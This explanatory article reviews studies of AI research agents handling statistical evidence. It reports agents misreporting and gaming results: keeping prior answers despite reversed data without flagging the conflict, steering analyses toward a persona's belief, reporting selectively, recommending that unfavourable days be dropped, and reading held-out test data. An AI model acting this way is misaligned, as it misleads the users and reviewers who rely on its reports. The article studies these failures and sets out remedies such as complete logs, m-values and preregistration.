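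The inspecting agent agreed well with human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But that figure averages over 45 kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues consider the group that includes unfixed flaws less reliable than the rest. Both studies count how often a behaviour occurred but don't measure how often it led to a wrong verdict.

### Rejecting one false claim and defending another

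In one run in Eulig's study, an agent responded well to contrary evidence and then ignored it a few steps later. The instructions falsely stated that electrons produce a larger share of their light early than muons do. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, measured the early light, found more of it from muons, and rejected the statement.

The agent then had to choose the best way to tell the particles apart, and it picked the spread of arrival times. It claimed that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons, even though its explanation predicts the clearest difference at that distance. It also rejected the early-light measure, saying that the direction of the difference was unreliable, but in its table muons had more early light at all three distances.

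| Distance | Early light, muons | Early light, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| 20 m | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| 25 m | 36.3% | 33.8% |

The spread of arrival times did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so the choice had some value. Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and found it in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. All five Claude agents that received the false statement rejected it, so this agent would have got full marks on a test that measured only whether agents reject false statements. Eulig was the only person who classified the runs and used a single simulation, so the study establishes that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

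### When the data point the other way

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether agents follow evidence that contradicts what they expect. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, such as which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. For each question, they had the same agents analyse three versions of the data: the original, one without the evidence for the correct answer, and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

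Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds correctly when the evidence is removed and when it is reversed. If the evidence is removed, the agent must change its answer or report that the data are inconclusive. If the evidence is reversed, the agent must switch to the answer the data now support.

| | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
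|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. Haiku, the least accurate model, followed the data most often, but the ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

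When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway. In one case, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it as "the only option left". The agents gave unsupported answers partly because they had to choose from a list. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the rate of unsupported answers among the agents given it, without reducing accuracy on the original data.

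That option did not help with reversed data, where the Claude agents kept the original answer in 30% of runs. Keeping it can be reasonable, because a failed test of a well-established hypothesis often means the test was faulty. For example, if biologists have confirmed many times that a gene marks a certain type of cell, a dataset that contradicts them may have mislabelled cells. But an agent that doubts the data should report it, and in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

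### What might cause it

Prior knowledge is the best supported of the proposed causes. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes, which left the data intact but kept the Claude agents from recognising the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the reversed data correctly, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have stopped them from accepting the result. Hiding the names also removes other cues, so Zhang and Li treat prior knowledge as an important cause but not necessarily the only one.

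A user can apply the same method by renaming the supplement "treatment X" and blood pressure "outcome Y" before the agent tests them. The new names would keep the agent from applying knowledge it needs for other parts of the work, such as the fact that exercise affects blood pressure, so it should choose the statistical model before the user changes the names.

Early commitment is another possible cause. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that in more than 20 runs on one problem, every agent proposed a variation on the same method. Agents that had settled on an approach kept adjusting it when they should have questioned it. Early commitment could explain this, but so could shared prior knowledge that keeps leading agents back to the same idea. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* comes closest to an experiment on early commitment, because it started some agents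 from the opening steps of an earlier failed run. This hardly changed their success rate on tasks with a set procedure, but success on those tasks doesn't measure whether an agent clings to a hypothesis.

Training could also be responsible. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which may favour agreeable answers, and partly on tasks that reward a finished solution. A model trained this way might learn to report a positive result when a test has failed. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared models trained in different ways. Fei and colleagues found the same failures in models from several developers, which could be due to a shared training method or to anything else the models have in common.

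### Whether better scaffolding can help

A language model's scaffold is the software that writes its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* argues that changing the scaffold won't fix how agents treat evidence. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the language model's reasoning ability for 41.4%.

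That comparison covers only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the agent calls its tools. Neither made the agent write down its beliefs or respond to a failed test. The 1.5% also concerns task success, and an agent can succeed while ignoring evidence. The study is therefore weak evidence against scaffolds designed for this problem. Fei and colleagues leave the question open, and suggest that the software could reject a report until the agent has fixed a flaw it found or changed its claim.

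Eulig tried a five-step scaffold that included writing a section headed "What could be wrong". With Claude Opus 4.6, wrong explanations fell from 3 of 5 runs to none of 5. With the Gemini models, both runs with the scaffold still contained a wrong explanation. The improvement for Claude is doubtful, because four of its five agents stopped using arrival times, the subject of the question, and so offered no explanation that could be wrong. Three of those four only counted the light particles.

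### Predictions fixed in advance

An agent that records a numerical prediction before an experiment will find it harder to reinterpret a failure as partial support. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 controlled an automated laboratory that grew thin films of a battery material. The agent chose the temperature for each of 18 experiments and predicted a measure of crystal quality. It alternated between temperatures where it expected success and ones where it expected failure.

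Three predictions failed, and the agent revised its explanation each time. It first expected 600 °C to be near the best temperature, but measured a quality of 0.001. It then assumed that the best temperature was lower and predicted failure at 700 °C. It measured 35.6, so it concluded that crystals form only above some threshold temperature. In the tenth experiment, it predicted 0.2 at 650 °C and measured 54.9. This led it to the best film, at 670 °C, with a quality of 61.6. The two largest advances came from experiments that the agent expected to fail. An agent looking only for confirmation might never have run them.

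The results are encouraging but don't show that the predictions caused the revisions, because Takahara and colleagues didn't test the agent without predictions for comparison. The agent also judged whether its own predictions had failed. It would have struggled to explain away a measurement of 54.9 after predicting 0.2, but an agent that predicts a p-value below 0.05 and gets 0.08 could do so much more easily.

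A prediction is also useless if it can't fail. One agent in the study by Fei and colleagues claimed that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would accept that it was wrong only if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three and the field had a stable core. Its search found that about 0.67% of the papers combined all three. The claim would have passed this test almost regardless of the state of the field, so passing was no evidence for it. The inspecting agent found tests designed this way in 44.6% of runs.

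For dataset E, the prediction should also state the dose needed to lower blood pressure. The agent can then check whether the dose in E was high enough before it runs the test, which settles whether a low dose would be a valid reason to discount a failed test.

### Records that tie belief to results

A prediction covers one experiment, but an agent also needs to track how each result changes its belief in a hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for this purpose. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and can change it only by attaching a piece of evidence and a written reason. The software rejects a verdict of "supported" if the probability is below 0.8 and a verdict of "refuted" if it is above 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it can mark it "dormant" and say why. Nobody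 can delete or overwrite an entry.

A reader can use the record to check how much weight the agent gave its evidence. In one materials study, the agent lowered its probability for a hypothesis about electron structure from 0.50 to 0.14. The odds fell from 1 to about 0.16, which is the combined likelihood ratio the agent gave the contrary evidence. That is slightly stronger evidence against the hypothesis than one failed test with 80% power. A reader who thinks the tests were weaker than that can dispute the ratio.

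Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that only planned and ran experiments, using the same model and three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol updated a belief after seeing evidence 78% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the design, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison shows that the agent used the protocol, but not that its verdicts were more accurate.

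The agent still sets its own probabilities, and some of them look too high. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis asserts everything the earlier ones did, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

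The protocol should stop agents from explaining away failed tests, but it also gives them a way to do so. A calculation or analysis can change a belief only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy. Otherwise, the result stays in the record but the belief doesn't change. An agent can therefore ignore a failed test by declaring it untrustworthy, which treats any doubt about the test as certainty that it was faulty.

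Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest giving this decision to a program or a separate agent. The record should also include the probability that the test was faulty, so that the agent still gives a doubtful result some weight. For dataset E, a 20% chance that the dose was too low would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.20, and the agent would have to lower its belief from 20% to about 5%.

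## Counting the analyses that were run but not reported

If the agent had not reported dataset E, which counted against the supplement, a reader would have seen four favourable results and had no reason to suspect a fifth. The strength of the reported evidence therefore depends on how many other analyses the agent ran.

### What an unreported search does to the evidence

Suppose an agent runs several independent tests of one hypothesis, each with 80% power and a 5% threshold, and reports only that it found a significant result. The chance that at least one of k tests is significant is 1 − 0.95^k if the hypothesis is false, which is 23% for five tests, and 1 − 0.2^k if it is true. The table gives the resulting likelihood ratios.

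| Tests run | Chance of at least one false alarm | Likelihood ratio of "a significant result" | Probability afterwards, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.01 | 20% |

The same sentence in a report can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence at all. Analyses of one dataset overlap, so false positives still build up, but more slowly than in the table.

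Non-significant results have the same problem. If the supplement does nothing and an agent runs 12 independent tests, the four lowest p-values will, on average, be about 0.08, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.31. The four favourable results in the supplement report were 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. If the agent ran seven more tests than it reported, those four results are close to what chance alone would produce.

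Agents sometimes suggest this kind of selection themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run online experiments. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief changes what an agent finds. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who favours immigration and one who opposes it. Both personas got the same data and the same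 instruction to analyse it rigorously.

Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked for ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, saw the results, and planned the next ten. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. With 20 agents per persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

On immigration, the two personas tended to report effects in opposite directions. Each estimated how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one percentage point, and their average estimates differed by 2.0 points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between those who expected immigration to reduce support and those who didn't was 2.8 points. On the other three questions, the agents' reports also leaned towards their personas.

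The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any link with welfare support. The personas still reached opposing conclusions, 0.8 points apart. The shuffled data favoured neither side, so the agents' choices must have produced the gap.

The instructions pushed the agents toward a particular result, although no prompt told them to search for one. Every round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question", and every agent had to vary its outcomes, samples and controls. A user who mentions a belief once and asks for a single analysis may see a smaller gap.

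### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace where the gap came from. In round 1, the opposed personas got nearly identical average results on all four questions. By round 10 the averages had moved apart, which the researchers attribute to exploration: the agents had come to try different kinds of models. The results that the agents finally reported were further apart than the round 10 averages, and this extra gap is due to selection, the agents' choice of which models to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

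The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration works. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones. The odds of an agent using flows were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona as with the anti-immigration one.

The agents also interpreted similar results differently. Two of them ran simple regressions and got almost the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent called the estimates "consistently negative" and treated them as a finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned further adjustments. That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to a positive estimate.

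A complete log lets a reader detect selection by comparing the reported model with the other 99. Exploration is harder to correct for, because the results of those 99 already tend in the same direction.

### Why reviewers passed the reports

An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). Reports from opposed personas passed the AI review at similar rates.

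The reviewers could not detect the search because they saw a summary of only one model, with its outcome, sample, controls and method, and not the 99 others. They were told to judge whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and not to treat a different defensible choice as a mistake. By that standard, most of the reports deserved to pass. Another agent had also audited each analysis before the review and repaired its statistical inference where needed, so the 86% applies to the analyses after those repairs.

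The AI reviewer is also a weak substitute for the experts. It agreed with their majority verdict on 28 of 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree about that often.

### What logs and code reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for selective reporting in two systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system runs several experiments and uses a language model to choose the most promising. That choice should be based on training and validation data, with the test data saved for one final check, because choosing by test score is like choosing an analysis by its p-value.

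The researchers took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst score. The AI Scientist v2 picked the best experiment 82% of the time before the swap and 31.5% afterwards. It never picked the worst experiment before the swap, but did so 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked the best experiment 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% afterwards.

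They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that is now outdated, to detect selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which contained it.

| Gemini's evidence | Selective projects flagged | Clean projects flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 1.3 |
| Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% | 70% | 2.5 |

The reviewer did little better than chance when it saw only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, it caught twice as many of the projects that had reported selectively, with almost no increase in false accusations, but it still missed a third of them. Across all four faults that Luo and colleagues studied, including leaked test data, its accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

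Even a reviewer who has the full record can approve slanted work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three questions, using four models and five prompts ranging from sceptical to openly encouraging p-hacking. Every agent had to report a quantity that the researchers had fixed in advance. An AI auditor read the complete transcript of each run and rejected 53–57% of runs under the two prompts that encouraged agents to seek confirmation, compared with 21–23% under the others.

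The auditor evidently caught many bad analyses. But among the runs it accepted, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed between the two extreme prompts by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and by 66 points on a question about programming with AI help. In the programming data, for example, agents given the most extreme prompt removed outliers much more often, which can be a defensible choice.

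An agent can reach a slanted verdict without slanted estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to prefer whichever defensible result best matched the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates hardly changed, from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping intervals, but the first agent's verdict still flipped. A reviewer should therefore check each analysis and also compare the verdict with all the logged estimates.

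A log also has to be complete. The software should write it automatically, so that the agent can't decide what to leave out, and it should cover every run. If a user starts the agent five times and keeps only one log, readers can't count the analyses from the other four runs.

### The m-value

With a log of many analyses, a reader can ask how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues call their answer the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would:

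m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

An m-value near 1 means the report sits in the middle of the range, and a small one means it sits at an edge. The method for estimating it, Agentic Bootstrap, has four steps:

1. **Personas.** A language model writes personas for, against and neutral on the question.
2. **Search.** Several agents per persona analyse the data, and the software logs every model they fit. For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000.
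3. **Review.** An AI reviewer discards analyses with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. **Comparison.** The user finds the share of remaining results at least as far out as the reported one, on the same side, and doubles it.

The whole process cost about $100 for the immigration question, and the same analyses can be used to judge any number of reports on it. The middle 95% of results ran from a z of −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one. One human team had reported a z of −12.2. The p-value was tiny, but the m-value was 0.03, because only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that negative.

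Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams' reports were random draws from the agents' analyses. Among significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers consider this a sign of substantial selective reporting.

### What the m-value depends on

That reading assumes the agents tried the same range of analyses as an unbiased human would. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent used. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data, and those agents also explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had in a similar earlier study. If the agents' range is too narrow, an honest but unusual human analysis will fall at its edge and look selective.

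The instructions also affect the range. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that the agents varied their analyses along seven dimensions the researchers had set beforehand. The mix of personas matters too, since adding more pro-immigration agents would shift the middle of the distribution and change every m-value.

Using a second model only partly addresses this. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4, the new distribution agreed with the first on 93% of decisions about whether an m-value was below 0.05. So the result is not specific to one model, but two models can miss the same things.

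A claim with a high m-value can still be false. If a benefit comes from exercise but no dataset records exercise, the benefit may appear in almost every analysis, and a claim that attributes it to the supplement would have an m-value near 1.

Gao and Xiao propose listing the choices instead of sampling them. One agent lists the defensible options for a published study, a second rejects invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, and a third runs every remaining combination. They applied this to ten studies from a management journal. In two of them, no valid combination gave a significant result in the published direction. The method prevents agents from choosing analyses based on their results, but it still depends on the first agent's list of options.

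The stock-market experiment shows why a list can be informative. When the agents estimated the trend in trading volume, one choice, whether to count dollars or shares, explained 95% of the variance in their answers. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports did reduce it, but mostly because the agents copied those reports.

### Replaying the agent

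An agent can be reset and run again, which allows a more direct correction. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They draw subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each, to see where the chosen analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally. They then let the agent start afresh on the subsamples and record how often it picks that analysis again:

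λ = how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable / how often it picks it overall

By Bayes' rule, the p-value corrected for selection is λ × p. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 2.42 on data about immigration and welfare, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. With that λ, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis, so its result needed no correction.

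In simulations, this brought false-positive rates back to about 5%. The agents' own corrections for multiple testing did not, because each agent chose which tests to correct for after seeing the data. Liu's instruction to account for every specification can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% rate.

Replay requires many extra runs and an agent that selects analyses consistently. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If the user reads a disappointing report and rewords the question, replaying the agent won't reveal the change.

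### Registering the main test in advance

Selection can't distort a test that the user fixed before anyone saw the results. In advance registration, the user records the hypothesis, the main test and the rules for excluding data in a time-stamped document. The agent can then run any number of other analyses without raising the registered test's 5% false-positive rate.

The document has to be specific. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents reached different verdicts even when the target quantity was fixed, because they could still choose the controls, the exclusions and how to calculate uncertainty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists further choices that arise when agents are the subject of a study, such as the model version, memory settings and number of runs. Researchers can change any of these after a disappointing result.

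Registration also has to happen before the results exist. An agent that already has the data can run 100 analyses in 15 minutes, then register the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to read food diaries and judge on which of two days people ate less. The researcher registers the prompt and settings, waits for the next suitable model to be released, and runs the registered analysis with it.

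The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other, or about 73% for each. The figure for the second task, the food diaries, is less impressive than it looks, because many of those false effects were probably chance, and chance results tend not to recur. The true rate was 50%, and the researchers counted 53% as a false effect. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time.

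The supplement agent has already seen the data, so waiting for a new model doesn't help it. It could register its test now and run it on a sixth dataset it has never opened. If no such dataset exists, the user can hide part of the data before the agent starts, though this reduces statistical power. Neither approach fixes a bad test, so a registered analysis that ignores exercise habits will still be biased.

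### Charging every test to an error budget

An agent that tests many hypotheses in a row can't register them all at the start, because it comes up with later ones after seeing earlier results. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) presents software that sets the threshold for every test from a running error budget, to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. Each test uses up some of the budget and each discovery adds some back, so thresholds get stricter during a run of tests that yield no discoveries.

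In one illustration with a target of 5%, the first threshold is 0.00027. The first hypothesis passes, which raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here. The agent can't use the ordinary threshold because the software makes and records the comparison.

In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true, an ordinary 5% threshold found 64% of the real effects, or 128. It also produced about 90 false positives, so 41% of the discoveries were false. With the budget, the share of false discoveries fell to 1.1%, but the software found only 29% of the real effects.

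A budget doesn't correct invalid p-values. In another of Sargsyan's examples, the software tested five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. The original test treated overlapping parts of the data as independent and gave three ideas p-values below 0.0001, so all three passed the budget. A valid test on separate data gave the same ideas p-values of 0.125 to 1.0, and none passed.

The software therefore runs the statistical test itself and gives each hypothesis its own held-out data. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the held-out data from the environment where the agent's code runs, though the main program doesn't use it yet. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to load any test data it could find, all of its working programs read the held-out file without the sandbox, and none did with it. The software still can't detect when the agent compares its idea with an unreasonably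 weak alternative, which would make almost any idea look good.

For the supplement agent, the largest gap is that the budget controls which single results count as discoveries but not what the agent concludes from the others. None of its five p-values would pass a 5% threshold, let alone one of 0.00027, so the software would record no discoveries. The agent could still write that the hypothesis is "supported by converging evidence". To control that conclusion, the user has to replace the agent's impression of the five results with a calculation that includes them all.

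## Combining the results by formula

Several formulas can combine a set of p-values into one. The table shows the combined p-values from three of these formulas for the supplement datasets, with and without the contrary dataset E. The last two columns assume that the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.6.

| | A–D, independent | All five, independent | A–D, correlated | All five, correlated |
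|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting directions | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Fisher's method (Brown's if correlated) | 0.044 | 0.094 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Stouffer's method | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Only two of the twelve p-values are below 0.05, and both calculations leave out dataset E and treat the tests as independent. Either including E or allowing for the correlation between the tests makes the result non-significant.

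Fisher's and Stouffer's methods need one-sided p-values that all test the same direction. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explains how to convert two-sided p-values. If the effect is in the predicted direction, the agent halves the p-value. Otherwise, it subtracts half the p-value from 1. Datasets C and E both have a two-sided p-value of 0.30, but E's effect is in the opposite direction from the prediction. An agent that halved both without checking the direction would enter 0.15 for E instead of 0.85, and Fisher's method would then give a combined p-value of 0.033 for all five datasets.

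### Counting directions

The agent's "converging evidence" is that four of the five results point in the predicted direction. If the supplement does nothing and the tests are independent, each result is equally likely to point either way, so all 32 possible patterns are equally likely. Six of them have at least four results in the predicted direction, so a count this high happens by chance 19% of the time. With only five tests, the count can pass a 5% threshold only if all five results point in the predicted direction.

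Counting the directions of results gives a p-value of 0.30 the same weight as one of 0.001. McKenzie and Brennan accept this method when only the directions are known, and warn that reviewers often use it without noticing when they write phrases such as "most studies found". They reject counting significant results, because a small study of a real effect will usually miss the significance threshold and be counted as a failure. As studies accumulate, the power of such a count tends towards zero unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

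### Fisher's method

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

When there is no effect, each −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so the total, X², for k independent tests follows one with 2k degrees of freedom. For datasets A to D, X² is 15.86 with 8 degrees of freedom, and a value at least that high occurs by chance 4.4% of the time. Dataset E adds only 0.33 to the total, while a test of a useless supplement adds 2 on average. The new total of 16.18 is therefore weaker evidence with five tests than 15.86 was with four, and the p-value rises to 0.094.

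If an agent always runs five tests and drops the one with the highest p-value before using Fisher's method, it will get a significant result 9.6% of the time when there is no effect, almost twice the intended 5%.

Fisher's method is most sensitive to the smallest p-value. Suppose one test gives 0.001 and another gives 0.999, which is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. The two should cancel out, but Fisher's method combines them into 0.008.

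### Stouffer's method

In Stouffer's method they do cancel out. It converts each p-value to a z-value, which is positive for results in the predicted direction and negative for the rest, then divides the sum by the square root of the number of tests:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Datasets A to D have z-values of 1.41, 1.28, 1.04 and 0.52. Their sum is 4.25, so Z is 4.25/2, or 2.12, and the p-value is 0.017. Dataset E has a z-value of −1.04, which cancels C. Including it lowers the sum to 3.21 and Z to 1.44, and raises the p-value to 0.075.

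Statisticians disagree about which method is better. *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) cites a proof that Fisher's is optimal under mild conditions and two works that recommend Stouffer's. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) builds on an older result that any reasonable formula is the most powerful in some situation, and works out which situation suits each. Stouffer's is best when the test statistics are normally distributed and the effect shifts them all by the same amount, so it is the natural choice for five similar studies of one supplement. The agent should choose a method before it sees the p-values, because choosing afterward would give it another way to search for a significant result.

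Stouffer's method can also give larger studies more weight, usually in proportion to the square root of the sample size. If dataset E had four times as many participants as each of the others, the combined p-value for all five datasets would be 0.22, and if it had a quarter as many, the p-value would be 0.035. The agent's report doesn't give the sample sizes, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the correct one.

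### Correcting for correlated tests

If the tests are correlated, their sum varies more by chance than either formula assumes. At a 5% threshold, the ordinary Stouffer formula gives false positives 19% of the time for five tests with a correlation of 0.6. Dividing the sum by √[k + k(k − 1)ρ] instead of √k corrects this, where k is the number of tests and ρ is their correlation. For all five datasets, the corrected z-score is 3.21/√17, or 0.78, and the p-value is 0.22. The correction is equivalent to replacing the number of tests with the effective number.

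Brown's method does the same for Fisher's:

1. **Mean.** The mean of X² is still 2k, which is 10 for five tests.
2. **Variance.** Independent tests would give a variance of 4k, or 20. Each pair of one-sided tests adds about 2 × (3.25ρ + 0.75ρ²), or 4.44 when ρ is 0.6. Ten pairs bring the variance to 64.4.
3. **Rescaling.** Dividing X² by variance/(2 × mean), here 3.22, gives 5.03.
4. **Comparison.** The agent compares this with a chi-squared distribution that has 2 × mean²/variance degrees of freedom, here 3.1. The p-value is 0.18.

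Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, tested these corrections on 30,910 genes. They simulated a trait unrelated to any gene, tested it against the many correlated variants within each gene, and combined the p-values. The uncorrected Fisher and Stouffer methods gave too many false positives. Brown's method kept the average false positive rate at about 5%, and the corrected Stouffer method was slightly above that. The p-values were two-sided, so the added variance had to be calculated with a different formula than for one-sided p-values. Brown's method did worse with the incorrect, one-sided formula.

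An agent with the raw data can account for the correlation without estimating it. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016) describes how to do this by shuffling. If the agent ran several analyses of one dataset, it shuffles the labels that say who took the supplement, reruns every analysis with the same shuffled labels, and combines the results. After thousands of shuffles, it knows how often chance gives a combined result as strong as the real one. Every shuffle preserves the overlap between the analyses, so the comparison allows for it.

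### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The upper limits on the likelihood ratios of datasets A to D were 1.8, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.02, and their product is about 3.8. If the prior probability is 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to at most about 3.8:9, a probability of about 30%. The hypothesis is still more likely false than true, even though Fisher's method gave a significant p-value of 0.044 for the same four results.

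The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. Fisher's p-value, like any p-value, doesn't depend on what results would be expected if the supplement worked, but the likelihood ratio does.

| What the hypothesis predicts | Likelihood ratio, A–D | Likelihood ratio, all five |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the separate upper limits | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| The same spread of p-values in every dataset, fitted to the results | 3.3 | 2.0 |
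| The same effect in every dataset, fitted to the results | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| An effect that each study had 80% power to detect | 0.16 | 0.0006 |

The last row shows how misleading a pooled p-value can be. If the supplement worked and each study had 80% power to detect its effect, the z-values should average about 2.5. The four favourable results average 1.06, which is closer to the zero expected from a useless supplement. So although their Stouffer p-value is 0.017, these four results are evidence against an effect of that size.

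Another weakness of multiplying the upper limits is that including dataset E doesn't lower the product, because E's limit is 1. The two middle rows correct this by applying one prediction to every dataset. A hypothesis that happened to predict exactly the right effect would exceed the product of 3.8 and reach 9.5. With E included, even that hypothesis would reach only 2.8, which would raise a 10% prior to 24%.

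### What a significant pooled result means

Fisher's method tests the null hypothesis that none of the studies has an effect. Rejecting it means that at least one of them probably does, which may be much less than the agent wants to claim. For pooled comparisons of two algorithms across datasets, *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that a significant result indicates only that one algorithm beats the other on at least one dataset.

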